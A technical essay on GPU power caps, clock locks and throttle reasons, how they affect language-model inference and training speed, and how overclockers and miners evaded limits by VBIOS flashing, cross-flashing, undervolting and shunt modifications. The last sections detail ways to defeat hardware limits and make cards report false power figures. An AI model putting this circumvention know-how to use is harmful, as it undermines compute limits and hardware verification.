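A cooler's thermal resistance is the number of degrees the chip warms for each watt it draws, and a better cooler has a lower one. Suppose a card has a limit of 85 °C and a cooler with a thermal resistance of 0.12 °C per watt. In a room at 25 °C, it can draw 500 W before it has to slow down. Chilling the air to 10 °C raises that to 625 W. Keeping the room at 25 °C but fitting a liquid cooler with a resistance of 0.08 °C per watt raises it to 750 W, so a card with a power limit of 700 W would then never reach its temperature limit.

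A lower temperature limit would not solve the problem. With a limit of 55 °C, the original card could draw only 250 W, but with both the liquid cooler and the colder air it could draw about 560 W. The owner could make both changes without modifying the firmware. The power a card could draw would also vary with the season and with the card's place in the server. A cold card would run at full speed until its cooler had warmed up, so the limit might not slow short jobs at all.

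### Throttle reasons and the power brake

When a GPU slows down, nvidia-smi can report why. NVIDIA's *NvmlClocksEventReasons* lists the possible reasons, which NVIDIA used to call throttle reasons and now calls clock event reasons. These are the main ones:

| Reported reason | Cause | Effect on the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Software power cap | The card would otherwise exceed its power limit | Falls as far as necessary |
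| Software thermal slowdown | The GPU or its memory is above its maximum operating temperature | Falls as far as necessary |
| Hardware thermal slowdown | The temperature has reached the higher threshold | Falls to half or less |
| Hardware power brake | A device outside the card has sent a signal | Falls to half or less |
| Sync boost | Another GPU in the same group is slower | The whole group keeps to the slowest member's clock |

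The list also includes a "board limit" and a "reliability" policy, which NVIDIA names without explaining. A more general entry, "hardware slowdown", covers the thermal slowdown, the power brake and a fast-acting protection against excessive power draw. It can also appear briefly during an ordinary clock change, so a single reading does not prove that anything is wrong. nvidia-smi keeps running totals for several of the reasons, which makes it easier to tell a brief event from a persistent one.

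Unlike the other controls, the power brake is triggered from outside the GPU to slow it down. For example, a server's power supply might trigger the brake when the supply is close to overload and software would take too long to lower the power limits.

A power brake that stays on can be hard to diagnose. In *Power consumption of GPUs does not go above 100W*, a 2023 post on NVIDIA's developer forum, a cluster administrator described a server with four GPUs that never drew more than 100 W. Training jobs ran considerably slower on it than on the cluster's other servers. nvidia-smi showed the power brake as active and the thermal slowdown as inactive, which suggested a problem with the server's power equipment rather than its cooling. The administrator asked whether the brake could be switched off, but nvidia-smi has no setting for this.

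The power brake lets another device slow a GPU down by sending it a signal. If it were used to impose a limit, though, it would depend on that signal reaching the card, and an owner who can open the server could presumably disconnect the signal.

### What an administrator can change

nvidia-smi displays many more limits than it can alter:

| Setting | Who can change it |
|---|---|
| Core and memory clock locks | An administrator, among the clocks that the card supports |
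| Negative offset to the curve | An administrator, on Rubin and later GPUs |
| Target temperature | An administrator, within a supported range and only on some cards |
| Slowdown and shutdown temperatures | The firmware; nvidia-smi only displays them |
| Maximum clock and the original voltage–frequency curve | The firmware and the tables in the VBIOS |
| Power brake | An external device, such as the power supply |

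nvidia-smi also reports a percentage called the EDPp multiplier, which relates to peak power and does not fit neatly into either group. NVIDIA describes it as a feature for system administrators, but neither nvidia-smi nor the programming library it is built on can change the value.

A clock lock works well against users who don't administer the machine, like the researcher on the shared A100 cluster, because removing a lock requires the same rights as setting one. Operators can also choose which controls to give users. NERSC, a US government supercomputing centre, lets its users set a power cap on their GPUs but not control the clock, according to Ma and colleagues.

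A clock lock cannot constrain the machine's own administrator. The command "nvidia-smi --reset-gpu-clocks" returns the core clock to its default behaviour and requires the same rights as the command that set the lock. An administrator who had agreed to run H200s at 780 MHz could restore their full speed within seconds, then lock them again before an inspection. To prevent this, the manufacturer would have to remove the higher frequencies from the firmware's tables, since nvidia-smi can select only clocks that the card supports.

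## How much do these limits slow a language model?

The effect of these limits on tokens per second depends mainly on whether the GPU's speed is limited at the time by arithmetic, memory bandwidth or the host computer that sends it instructions. Locking an H200 at 780 MHz lowers its peak arithmetic rate to 43% of the rated figure, but a chatbot running on it may generate answers almost as fast as before. A power cap of about 300 W may not slow one H200 at all, yet may halve the speed of another that is serving more users.

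### Decode under a power cap

The most detailed test of power caps and clock limits during decode is the H200 study by Ma and colleagues. They ran five models of about 4 billion parameters on one GPU. Three use attention in every layer, so for each new token they read a stored record of all earlier tokens, called the key-value cache, which grows with the text. The other two replace most of their attention layers with recurrent layers, which condense the earlier text into a summary of fixed size. The researchers tested five power caps from 280 to 700 W and five clock settings from 390 to 1,980 MHz, with batches of 1 to 32 requests and outputs of about 1,000 to 64,000 tokens.

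The caps changed the number of tokens per second by no more than 3% when a model answered a single request with up to 32,000 output tokens, or a batch of up to 32 requests with about 1,000 output tokens each. The GPU drew less than 300 W in all these cases. For example, one model with ordinary attention drew 215 W under the 700 W cap and 211 W under the 280 W cap when it answered a single request with 1,000 tokens, so the control loop did not need to lower the clock.

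Large batches with long outputs were the exception. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8* that requests in a batch share each fetch of the weights, but every request has its own key-value cache. A GPU writing 32 long texts at once must therefore read 32 long caches at every step. In Ma's tests, this work pushed the attention models' power draw towards 700 W, and a 280 W cap cut their token throughput by up to 44%. The recurrent models have much less to read, and one of them kept its speed.

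Similarly, Kim, Lee and colleagues found that an H100 capped at 400 W decoded at nearly the same speed as an uncapped one.

### Decode under a clock lock

In the H200 study, locking the clock usually slowed the model very little, even though a lock, unlike a power cap, slows the cores when the GPU is far below its power limit. Raising the clock setting from 1,590 to 1,980 MHz changed the median decode speed by less than 0.1% and increased power by about 9%. In half of the configurations, the lower setting was slightly faster. At 780 MHz, with 1,000 output tokens, nearly every combination of model and batch size slowed by about 1% or less, and the largest slowdown was 4%.

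With single requests and short outputs, the models first differed at 390 MHz, where two of the three attention models slowed down and the other three models did not. Long outputs in large batches needed higher clocks. With 16,000 output tokens and batches of at least 16 requests, the same two attention models needed 1,590 MHz to stay within 5% of their full speed. The third attention model, which compresses its key-value cache, needed only 1,185 MHz.

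This is partly because decode is memory-bound and the lock doesn't change the memory clock. The GPU was also idle for much of these tests. To produce one token, it runs a long series of small programs called kernels. Ma and colleagues used "eager execution", in which the host computer starts the kernels one by one. At the default clock and with short outputs, kernels were running less than half of the time for every model and batch size. The GPU spent the rest of the time waiting for the host.

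As an invented example, suppose the host starts a new kernel every 50 microseconds and each takes 20 microseconds to run, so the GPU is idle for the other 30. If a lower clock makes each kernel take 40 microseconds, the idle time falls to 10, but the next kernel still starts on schedule and the user sees no change. The model slows down only when the kernels take longer than 50 microseconds.

These gaps come from the software, and an operator can remove most of them. One method, CUDA graphs, records the series of kernels in advance so that the host doesn't have to start each one. Ma and colleagues warn that this would raise the power draw towards the cap and change the response to the clock. Their study covers only one GPU, one serving program and small models that use all their weights for every token. They repeated the main decode tests with a newer driver and got the same pattern, so the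 driver is unlikely to be responsible. Still, a loss of 1% at 780 MHz is probably close to the best case.

Results from a busier server support that reading. In *Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving*, Kim, Yoo and colleagues (2026) tested a server with eight B200s, which are Blackwell data-centre GPUs. The server ran a 480-billion-parameter model with 48 requests in progress. Four GPUs handled prefill and the other four handled decode, an arrangement that many large services use. A low clock lock on the decode GPUs reduced token throughput by 31% to 33%. A higher lock, chosen to preserve speed, reduced it by 3% to 9% and saved little power.

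These figures somewhat overstate the effect of the decode locks, because the team also slowed the prefill GPUs in the same tests, and it did not publish the frequencies. But a loss of about a third is so much larger than 1% that the small-model results can't be applied to a large service.

### Why a cap can do nothing and then a great deal

*Where Does the Energy Go?* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the sharpest response to a power cap. Two RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell cards, each with a maximum limit of 600 W, ran a 27-billion-parameter model that solved mathematics problems one at a time. The model wrote about 48 tokens per second at 600, 500 and 400 W per card. At 300 W, its speed fell by a factor of 3.1, to roughly 15 tokens per second.

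Each card drew about 420 W when no cap limited it, so the 500 and 600 W caps never engaged. The 400 W cap reduced the power, but the cores had been waiting for memory part of the time, so they could run a little slower and still keep up. At 300 W, the cores could no longer keep up with memory, and their speed began to determine the model's speed.

The fall can be steep because the control loop can take power only from the cores. Suppose that 250 of the card's 420 W go to memory and other parts that the loop can't slow, which leaves 170 W for the cores. (The split is invented.)

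| Cap | Power left for the cores | Fall in the cores' power | Resulting fall in the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 W | 170 W | None | None |
| 400 W | 150 W | 12% | 4% to 12% |
| 300 W | 50 W | 71% | 33% to 71% |

The smaller figure in each range applies if the voltage falls in proportion to the clock, and the larger one applies if the voltage is already at its minimum. A cap 20 W below the natural draw slows the cores only a little, but lowering it by another 100 W removes most of their remaining speed.

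The B200 shows a similar curve. Kim, Yoo and colleagues ran a 235-billion-parameter model and lowered the power cap on a decode GPU step by step. Throughput in tokens per second stayed flat down to about 430 W, then dropped by 36% at 350 W.

The cliff is hard to locate. When the team ran an early version of its automatic search 30 times on one combination of model and server, 21 of the searches chose caps between 460 and 500 W. Others chose caps as high as 808 W, and two chose no cap. The curve is so flat above the cliff that small random variations in speed change the result a lot. A later version took repeated measurements and gave more consistent results.

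An average can also hide a slowdown that users would notice. One cap that the early search chose, at about 65% of the GPU's natural draw, kept total tokens per second within the team's tolerance. But in most runs the longest pauses between tokens exceeded the service's limit.

The two studies appear to disagree about which control is better, mostly because they set their power caps at different levels. Ma and colleagues call power capping an illusion for most decode work and recommend clock locks. Kim, Yoo and colleagues, whose employer is developing a commercial power controller, got more tokens per joule from a cap than from either of the locks they tried. Ma and colleagues' lowest cap on the H200 was above what the GPU drew in most decode tests, whereas Kim, Yoo and colleagues deliberately set their caps on the B200 at 80% to 90% of the natural draw. Neither result is encouraging for someone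 who wants to slow a model by a chosen amount, because a cap above the natural draw does nothing, and the useful range below it is narrow and varies with the model and the software.

The slowdown also depends on the number of users. Luo and colleagues ran the same two cards as a chat server receiving four requests per second. A 300 W cap used slightly less energy per token than a 400 W cap, so the speed could not have fallen threefold. If the cards used all the power the cap allowed, the published figures imply a slowdown of roughly a tenth. The study does not explain why the single request slowed so much more, and it covers only one server and one model.

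### Busy servers and prefill

A commercial service normally keeps its GPUs busier than a single user can. *AI Application Benchmarking* (2026), another study from the computing centre in Erlangen, measured this case. *AI Application Benchmarking* (2026) ran Llama 3 8B, an openly available model with 8 billion parameters, on servers with four H100s or four H200s. It used the largest batch that each server could run reliably. This table gives the speed at each cap as a share of the speed at 700 W:

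| Power cap | H100, tokens per second | H200, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 700 W | 100% | 100% |
| 600 W | 98% | 95% |
| 500 W | 93% | 85% |
| 400 W | 84% | 75% |
| 300 W | 67% | 52% |
| 200 W | 36% | 24% |

A 300 W cap nearly halved the output of a busy H200, but a 280 W cap made no measurable difference when the same kind of GPU handled a single request. The H200 lost more speed than the H100 at every cap because its faster memory uses a larger share of the available power, as in the matrix tests by Ujeniya and colleagues, and because it was faster than the H100 at full power.

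The study also included AMD's MI300X, but caps below 400 W did not reliably limit its power draw. A cap that works on one vendor's hardware may therefore fail on another's.

Both limits affect prefill more directly than decode. In a simulation, *Prefill vs. Decode Bottlenecks* (2025) attributed nearly all of prefill time to computation, compared with less than 20% of decode time. Ma and colleagues found that the main matrix calculations in prefill ran as fast as the clock allowed, so a lower clock would slow them. These calculations ran at 1,500 to 1,600 MHz under the centre's 600 W limit, so locking the clock at 780 MHz would make them take about twice as long.

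Almost any reduction in an H100's power limit would force its clock down when it multiplies large matrices of 8-bit numbers. Kim, Lee and colleagues report that the GPU drew about 690 of its 700 W during this work, even though it reached less than 60% of its peak arithmetic rate.

The slowdown a user notices depends on how the time is split between reading the prompt and writing the answer. Suppose a 780 MHz lock doubles the reading time and adds 1% to the writing time. A chatbot that normally reads for 1 second and writes for 19 would take about 21.2 seconds instead of 20, an increase of 6%. A program that normally spends 10 seconds reading long documents and 2 seconds writing a short verdict would take about 22 seconds instead of 12, an increase of 84%.

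The B200 tests are a measured example of the first kind. Kim, Yoo and colleagues simulated software agents that make repeated calls to the 480-billion-parameter model. In the most economical setting, they ran the prefill GPUs at about 1,155 MHz and capped each decode GPU at about 500 W, and the average request took 4.9% longer.

### Training

Training is mostly compute-bound, because the model processes many tokens at once and calculates a correction to every weight. *A principled approach for energy-efficient training via phase-aware GPU frequency tuning* (Braga, Kemme and colleagues, 2026) found that the two main stages of calculation took roughly nine-tenths of the training time in the language models it measured. Most of the rest went to updating the weights and exchanging data between GPUs.

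In their tests of Llama 3 8B on four A100s, training took 5% longer at 1,290 MHz than at the A100's maximum of 1,410 MHz, and 18% longer at 1,170 MHz. Purely compute-bound work would take 9% and 21% longer, respectively. Training therefore lost nearly as much speed as the peak-rate formula predicts, whereas halving the clock on the H200 often slowed decode by 1%.

The effect of a power cap varies more. *AI Application Benchmarking* also reports tests of training Llama 3 8B. The H200 processed 35% fewer tokens per second at 400 W than at 700 W, and 74% fewer at 200 W. The 200 W cap is 71% below 700 W, so speed fell by slightly more than the power limit. The H100 slowed by only 18% at 400 W, perhaps because its slower memory was already limiting its speed at full power.

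Colangelo, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training*, carried out the broadest set of measurements. They work for Emerald AI, a company that wants data centres to reduce their demand when the electricity grid is under strain. They trained four language models with 21 to 71 billion parameters on 8 to 32 H200s, in 131 runs of about half an hour each, with caps from 200 to 700 W. For every training job they calculated a ratio:

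flexibility = percentage cut in power ÷ percentage loss of tokens per second, averaged over the caps

A ratio of 1 means that speed falls in step with power, and a higher ratio means that the job keeps more of its speed. The results ranged from 1.10 to 2.67. As a rough guide, the third column below applies each median ratio to a 30% cut in power:

| Training job | Median ratio | Approximate loss of tokens per second |
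|---|---|---|
| Dense model | 1.27 | 24% |
| Mixture-of-experts model, training from scratch | 1.43 | 21% |
| Mixture-of-experts model, fine-tuning | 2.10 | 14% |

The caps again slowed the cores and not the memory, so jobs that depended more on memory lost less speed. A dense model uses all its weights for every token. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sections, or "experts", so it does less arithmetic for each weight it fetches from memory. Only the difference between dense models and mixture-of-experts fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model with a shorter round of training, was statistically clear.

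In a smaller set of tests, the H100's ratios were close to the H200's. But the two GPUs differed greatly when training Llama 3 8B, so the model and the training software probably matter as much as the chip.

Older hardware shows the same general pattern, with small losses at first and much larger ones as the cap falls. In *Great Power, Great Responsibility*, McDonald, Li and colleagues (2022) trained BERT, an early language model, on groups of between 2 and more than 400 V100s. Lowering the cap from 250 to 150 W lengthened training by an average of 6.8%, and lowering it to 100 W lengthened training by 31.4%. Inference slowed more, taking 23% longer at 150 W and more than twice as long at 100 W. BERT reads a whole text in parallel and does not write an answer token by token, so this workload resembles prefill.

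In *From Words to Watts*, Samsi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) report the best-known early result for a model that does write answers. They ran LLaMA 65B on four A100s with 64 requests in each batch. Lowering the power cap from 250 to 175 W, a 30% cut, increased the running time by an average of 6.7%. Lowering it to 150 W increased the running time by 19.5%. At 150 W, the token rate fell by 13% for answers of up to 256 tokens and by 18% for longer ones.

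### The same limit, different speeds

The table compares the limits' effect on the GPU's peak arithmetic rate with their effect on tokens per second. The prefill figure comes from the calculation above, and the other changes in tokens per second are measurements. Peak rates under the H200 lock are relative to the rated figure at 1,830 MHz.

| Kind of work | Limit | Peak operations per second | Tokens per second |
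|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, single request or short outputs (H200) | 280 W cap | Almost unchanged, as the cap rarely engages | Less than 3% lower |
| Decode, single request or small batch, short outputs (H200) | 780 MHz lock | 57% lower | About 1% lower |
| Decode, large batch and long outputs (H200) | 280 W cap | Lower, by a varying amount | Up to 44% lower |
| Decode, large batch and long outputs (H200) | 780 MHz lock | 57% lower | More than 5% lower for the three attention models |
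| Busy server (H200) | 400 W cap | Lower, by a varying amount | 25% lower |
| Prefill (H200) | 780 MHz lock | 57% lower | About 50% lower |
| Training Llama 3 8B (H200) | 400 W cap | Lower, by a varying amount | 35% lower |
| Training Llama 3 8B (A100) | 1,170 MHz lock | 17% lower | 15% lower |

The number of operations a GPU performs for a given model scales roughly with the number of tokens. During light decode, a 780 MHz lock therefore cuts the GPU's peak operations per second by more than half but only slightly reduces the number it actually performs.

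Under either limit, the maximum token rate depends on the workload. The two Blackwell cards that Luo and colleagues tested drew about 840 W together while writing 48 tokens per second for one request at a time. When the cards ran the same model as a chat server receiving 16 requests per second, they drew 802 W and wrote 1,494 tokens per second, about 31 times as many, because the requests shared each fetch of the weights. Batching requests can often recover far more output than a power cap takes away, although each user may wait longer for an answer.

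How often a cap limits the GPU also depends on the traffic. Kim, Yoo and colleagues changed only the requests sent to a B200, keeping the model and decode cap the same. The cap limited the GPU 94% to 99% of the time with ordinary chat traffic, but only 13% to 24% of the time with more than 32 simulated agents running at once and pausing between calls.

A clock lock sets an upper bound on the tokens per second a GPU can process with a particular model and number format. A dense model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion operations per token, at two operations per weight and not counting attention. An H200 at 780 MHz has a peak of 422 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it could process at most about 26,000 tokens per second with that model. The bound would be about 3,000 for a dense model with 70 billion parameters. Switching to 8-bit numbers would double both figures, and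 a mixture-of-experts model could go higher still because it uses only some of its weights for each token.

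## How did overclockers and miners get around the limits?

An administrator can undo a clock lock or a lowered power limit with one command, but cannot set a power limit above the maximum stored in the VBIOS. For many years, owners got past that maximum by rewriting the VBIOS. Cards did not verify a signature on the VBIOS image, so they would start from an edited one. Other owners left the limits alone and got more work from the same power, and a few altered the circuit that measures power draw.

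Overclockers wanted the highest speed and cared little about how much electricity they used. Miners ran their cards day and night, and many slowed the cores down to save on electricity.

### Editing the tables

Hobbyists found where each setting was stored in the VBIOS tables and wrote programs to edit the tables. Owners could then raise the maximum power, allow a higher voltage, extend the clock range or make the fans respond sooner to the extra heat. The GPU's control loop worked as before, but with a different target.

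Owners of NVIDIA cards could flash a modified BIOS until about 2014 or 2015, according to Peddie's *Flasher plays dangerously with Nvidia cards*. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's GeForce GPU BIOS Signature Lock Finally Defeated By New Modding Tools* reports that overclocks of 25% or more were common around 2010.

The GTX 750 Ti, a small gaming card from February 2014, is a good example of what a higher power limit was worth. Miners liked it because it produced many hashes per watt. Crypto Mining Blog's *How to Increase the GeForce GTX 750 Ti Power Target Limit* (2014) explains that mining soon pushed the card to its limit, which software could lower but not raise. NVIDIA advertised the card as a 60 W product, but the default limit on the blog's cards was 38.5 W. One edited image that Crypto Mining Blog published allowed 65.5 W. The blog also built a machine with six of the cards and measured its hash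 rate at each stage:

| Settings | Thousand hashes per second, six cards | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Factory | 1,480 | |
| Overclocked in software | 1,615 | 9% |
| Overclocked, with a higher power limit in the VBIOS | Just over 1,700 | About 5% |

The last 5% took so much extra electricity that Crypto Mining Blog decided it was not worth having.

Overclockers used modified BIOS images to raise power limits for a little more speed. A forum post titled *Titans & GTX780's at 1.4Ghz with unlocked voltage control* links to an image with a 440 W limit for the GTX Titan, which NVIDIA rated at 250 W. bit-tech's *Modified BIOS pushes the Titan X to 1,550MHz* (March 2015) described an image for the later Titan X that raised the power target by 21% and permitted a higher voltage. The clock in the headline is 44% above the card's official boost clock of 1,075 MHz, but by the cube law,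 21% more power allows only about 7% more clock. Most of the gain probably came from headroom that the card already had under its original BIOS.

HotHardware dates NVIDIA's signature checks to the GeForce 900 series, but workarounds did not stop immediately. The Titan X belongs to the same generation of chips, and Crypto Mining Blog's *How to Raise the Power Target Limit on GeForce GTX 970* shows miners still raising the limits of 900-series cards in December 2014.

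### Turning a cheap card into a dearer one

Chipmakers often sell one chip as several products, with some of its cores disabled in the cheaper ones. If the VBIOS disabled the cores, an owner could re-enable them by cross-flashing the more expensive card's VBIOS image.

The best-documented case is AMD's Radeon HD 6950, which went on sale in December 2010 together with the faster HD 6970. W1zzard (2010), in *AMD Radeon HD 6950 to HD 6970 Mod*, explains that AMD could disable cores either by burning fuses, which nobody knew how to reverse, or by setting a value in the VBIOS. AMD normally used fuses for cards on sale and kept the VBIOS method for samples, but the first HD 6950s to reach the shops had only the VBIOS lock. Flashing the HD 6970's VBIOS onto one of these cards activated all 1,536 of the chip's arithmetic units and made it effectively as fast as an HD 6970 at the same clocks. An HD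 6970 cost $75 to $100 more, according to Legit Reviews' *Unlocking The AMD Radeon HD 6950 to 6970*.

Owners sent W1zzard their results for 696 cards. The extra cores worked on 672 and produced errors in the picture on 23, and one card did not unlock. Owners chose whether to report, so the true success rate may have been lower than 97%. Even so, AMD had evidently disabled working cores in most of these cards to create a cheaper product.

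After the flash, the converted card still reached its power limit earlier than a real HD 6970 did, and in a stress test it drew only 202 W and ran more slowly. Legit Reviews also found that the power limit was the main obstacle, and measured almost no gain in some tests from unlocking the cores alone. But AMD's driver let owners raise the limit by up to 20%. When W1zzard raised it, the card drew 252 W, 27 W above the rating for its power connections. He considered this harmless, but Legit Reviews advised readers to stop at 10% to 12%.

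Converting NVIDIA's GTX 465, from 2010, was much riskier. Some of these cards were GTX 470s with a slower card's BIOS image, and only those with ten memory chips were suitable for conversion. In one test, quoted in the forum thread *gtx 465 is seeing a 50 unlock rate with 10 memory chips*, two out of four such cards passed every benchmark after conversion. A tester quoted in another thread, *gtx 465*, had flashed 12 cards: four unlocked, three accepted the new image but did not unlock, and five stopped working, though the tester still hoped to revive them.

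Memory could be locked in the same way. In July 2016, TechPowerUp's *AMD Retail Radeon RX 480 4GB to 8GB Memory Unlock Mod Works* reported that some 4 GB retail cards carried 8 GB of memory chips, although AMD had suggested that only review samples did. After a BIOS flash, a 4 GB retail card performed as well as the 8 GB model. On a smaller AMD card, the RX 460, an edited BIOS raised the number of active arithmetic units by 14%, from 896 to 1,024. Quick tests showed performance gains of only 7% to 9%, according to Legit Reviews' *AMD Radeon RX 460 BIOS Update Unlocks 1024 Stream Processors*.

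All of these conversions depended on working hardware already on the board. A new image could not repair a faulty core, reverse a fuse or add a missing memory chip. But it could make a card report a false identity, and swindlers used this to sell cheap cards as expensive ones. According to HotHardware, NVIDIA introduced signatures because of this fraud.

### More speed from less voltage

Undervolting leaves the power limit where it is and gets more speed out of the watts it allows. Dynamic power is proportional to voltage² × frequency, so if the power stays the same, a lower voltage leaves room for a higher clock:

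new clock ÷ old clock = (old voltage ÷ new voltage)²

With 10% less voltage, the clock can rise by up to 23% at the same power, because 1 ÷ 0.9² ≈ 1.23. With 5% less, it can rise by up to 11%. The chip also has to remain stable, which is hard because lowering the voltage and raising the clock both reduce the same safety margin.

That margin exists because a vendor has to choose voltages that will work for every chip it sells, in every computer and with every program. Papadimitriou, Chatzidimitriou and colleagues (2020), in *Exceeding Conservative Limits*, surveyed measurements of four NVIDIA cards from the early 2010s. These cards normally ran at about 1.09 volts, and some programs still ran correctly at up to 20% less. One study in the survey divided the margin into three parts:

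| What the margin covers | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Manufacturing differences between chips | 0.07 V |
| Temperature | 0.02 V |
| Voltage noise | 0.10 V |

Voltage noise accounts for the largest part of the spare voltage. When many SMs start work at the same moment, the current surges and the voltage at the transistors dips briefly. If it dips too far, a signal arrives late and the result is wrong. Some programs cause deeper dips than others, so the lowest safe voltage depends on the program as well as the chip. On one card, removing the spare voltage saved 8% to 25% of the energy, depending on the program.

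An owner who runs one program on one card can test how much of the voltage margin that combination needs. The vendor can't do this for millions of cards and unknown programs, so a good chip in a cool case has a lot of voltage to spare, while another card of the same model may have little.

Price, Clark and colleagues (2014), in *Optimizing performance-per-watt on GPUs in High Performance Computing*, carried out a careful test on a data-centre card. The team, which included radio astronomers and two NVIDIA employees, needed cheap computing for large telescopes. They fitted a Tesla K20 with water cooling, edited its firmware so that they could choose voltage and clock separately, and ran a compute-bound program that combines signals from many antennas. These are the results at a chip temperature of 50 °C:

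| Core clock | Core voltage | Board power | Billion operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 705 MHz | Factory (0.95 to 1.06 V) | 153.9 W | 2,064 |
| 705 MHz | 0.875 V | 122.1 W | 2,064 |
| 905 MHz | Factory (0.95 to 1.06 V) | 181.6 W | 2,636 |
| 905 MHz | 0.875 V | 144.4 W | 2,636 |

From the first row to the last, the card's speed rose 28% and its power fell 6%. An extra 200 MHz added 27.7 W at the factory voltage and 22.3 W at the lower one. That 19% reduction matches what the rule for dynamic power predicts for a 10% voltage cut.

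If the same line had continued, the card would have reached its original 154 W at about 990 MHz and 0.875 volts, but instability limited its speed before power did. At 905 MHz, its results were already wrong whenever the chip was hotter than 70 °C. The program did not crash, and the team noticed the errors only because they compared the output with a CPU calculation. At 0.9 volts and 1,005 MHz, the GPU froze.

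Neural networks may tolerate more errors than astronomy does. *Faults That Fortify* (2026) lowered the voltage of real GPUs until they made random errors, and found that image-recognition networks lost no significant accuracy. But in a long training run on thousands of GPUs, one bad value can spread to all of them, and the study does not establish how far an operator could safely lower the voltage there.

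Undervolting lets a card do more work while staying under its power cap, so a cap that limits a factory card to a certain speed will not limit an undervolted one to the same speed. Under a clock lock, undervolting saves electricity but does not change the peak speed.

### Why Ethereum miners slowed their cores

Ethereum, the largest cryptocurrency mined mainly on GPUs, paid miners according to their hash rate until 2022. Electricity was their main running cost, so they aimed for a high hash rate per watt.

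Ethereum's designers had made its hashing algorithm depend on memory. Each hash needs 64 reads of 128 bytes, or 8,192 bytes in all, from scattered places in a data set of several gigabytes, which is far too big for the GPU's cache. The maximum hash rate follows from the memory bandwidth:

hashes per second ≤ memory bytes per second ÷ 8,192

The RTX 3070's memory delivers about 435 billion bytes per second while mining at factory settings, which gives a ceiling of 53 million hashes per second. Tom's Hardware's *How to Optimize Your GPU for Ethereum Mining (Updated)* (2021) measured about 52 million. The site then tuned this card and many others, raising the memory speed and in most cases lowering the core clock:

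| Card | Factory, million hashes per second | Tuned, million hashes per second | Power when tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3070 | About 52 | 61.3 | 123 W |
| RTX 3080 | 85 | 93.9 | 234 W |
| RTX 3090 | 105 | 106.5 | 279 W |
| RX 6700 XT | About 40 | 47.1 | 120 W |
| RX 6800 XT | About 60 | 64.5 | 186 W |

On the RTX 3070, running the memory 18% faster raised the hash rate by 18%. Raising the core clock from an average of 960 MHz to 1,900 MHz made the card draw much more power but did not change the hash rate. Single-user decode on a language model responds to the core clock in much the same way, because memory bandwidth limits both workloads.

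The RX 6800 XT shows the power saving most clearly. Tuning lowered its clock from the factory 2,434 MHz to 1,206 MHz and cut its power draw by a third, from 281 W to 186 W. Its hash rate rose by about 7%, so hashes per watt went up by roughly 60%. Two sister cards with the same memory, one with fewer cores and one with more, had practically the same tuned hash rate. The RTX 3090 gained almost nothing because its memory was already close to 110 °C and could not go much faster.

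The 95 W saved on the RX 6800 XT amounts to about 830 kilowatt-hours over a year of continuous mining, or $96 per card at 11.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. GPU settings determined most of a miner's electricity bill, because the rest of a purpose-built machine could run on as little as 20 W, according to *Ethereum Emissions* (2021). The same study found a median of 109 W per GPU in one collection of miners' benchmarks, although that includes small cards as well as tuned large ones.

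Miners using AMD's Polaris cards, the RX 400 and 500 series, edited the VBIOS to shorten the memory timings, which are the delays the GPU must leave between commands to the memory. The VBIOS holds a set of timings for each range of memory clocks, and the delays at the highest clocks are long enough for every memory chip to keep up. Shorter delays let the memory handle more scattered reads per second at the same clock, which Ethereum mining needed.

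In July 2017, Next Currency (2017) reported that one such card made just over 25 million hashes per second with edited timings, 25% more than before, on about 15% less power. That is 47% more hashes per watt. More aggressive settings gave almost 27 million, but the writer judged that the gain was not worth the extra electricity cost. Tom's Hardware chose not to flash its Polaris cards, and its hash rates were about 10% below the best that other sites had published. By then AMD's own software offered a choice of faster timings, which made part of the modification official.

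The most efficient setting was not always the most profitable. In a TechPowerUp test of mining Zcash, another cryptocurrency, lower power limits raised efficiency by almost 40%, but profit peaked at a limit of 70% to 80%. Coins were worth so much at the time that cutting power further lost more in mining revenue than it saved in electricity. The most profitable limit would have been lower when coin prices fell or electricity became more expensive.

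Most of this tuning stayed within the vendors' limits, and on NVIDIA's cards it often included a lower power cap. Even so, it made power draw a less reliable guide to how much work a card did. A 190 W cap, about a third below the RX 6800 XT's draw at factory settings, would not have reduced the tuned card's hash rate.

### False power readings

An owner can also alter the board's current sensing instead of the firmware, so that the firmware calculates a lower power than the card draws. Igor's Lab, a German hardware site, explains that the GPU never measures the resistance of its shunt resistor and relies on a stored value. If the true resistance were half the stored value, the firmware would calculate 240 W for a card drawing 480 W and would not lower the clock to enforce the power limit. This leaves the control loop and the stored limit intact, and any signature on the firmware remains valid.

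Some cards have a partial check. An RTX 3090 compares its current sensors and drops to 210 MHz if they disagree, according to Igor's Lab's *Unleashed unicorn on a flight of fancy*. But this check misses any error that all the sensors share. On the site's altered card, the software showed an average of 279 W when the true figure was 478 W. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 beats RTX Pro 6000 in tests after shunt mod* describes a newer card that reported about 500 W while a separate meter on the power cable, which the alteration could not affect, showed 660 to 700 W.

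The gains were modest:

| Card | Increase in power | Increase in benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | 20% | 3.6% |
| RTX 5090 for laptops | 43% | 10.8% |

The first row comes from Igor's Lab and the second from Killian (2025), in *Ill-Advised Shunt Mod Can Give GeForce RTX Laptops A Massive FPS Boost*. The cube law would give gains of 6% and 13%. Both cards' factory limits already allowed most of their speed. A card with a much tighter limit would gain far more from the same alteration, because the first watts added above a low cap raise the clock speed the most.

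### What it cost them

A bad flash could leave a card unable to start, as happened with the five GTX 465s. Many such cards could be recovered. The HD 6950 had a switch that selected a second, untouched VBIOS, and Peddie notes that a computer with graphics built into its main processor can still start and write a working image back to the card. Too much voltage, however, could destroy the chip.

Instability was more common than outright failure. Kryptex, a mining service, warns that edited memory timings can make the driver stop responding or crash the computer. A crash is obvious to the owner, whereas the K20's wrong answers were noticed only when someone checked them. Miners could tolerate occasional errors because a bad hash does almost no harm, and a gamer may not notice a wrong pixel.

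Constant mining also wore cards out. Tom's Hardware staff had seen fans and voltage regulators burn out on gaming cards that ran around the clock, and advised against keeping memory near 100 °C. Lower core power reduced this wear, but faster memory added to it on cards with poor memory cooling.

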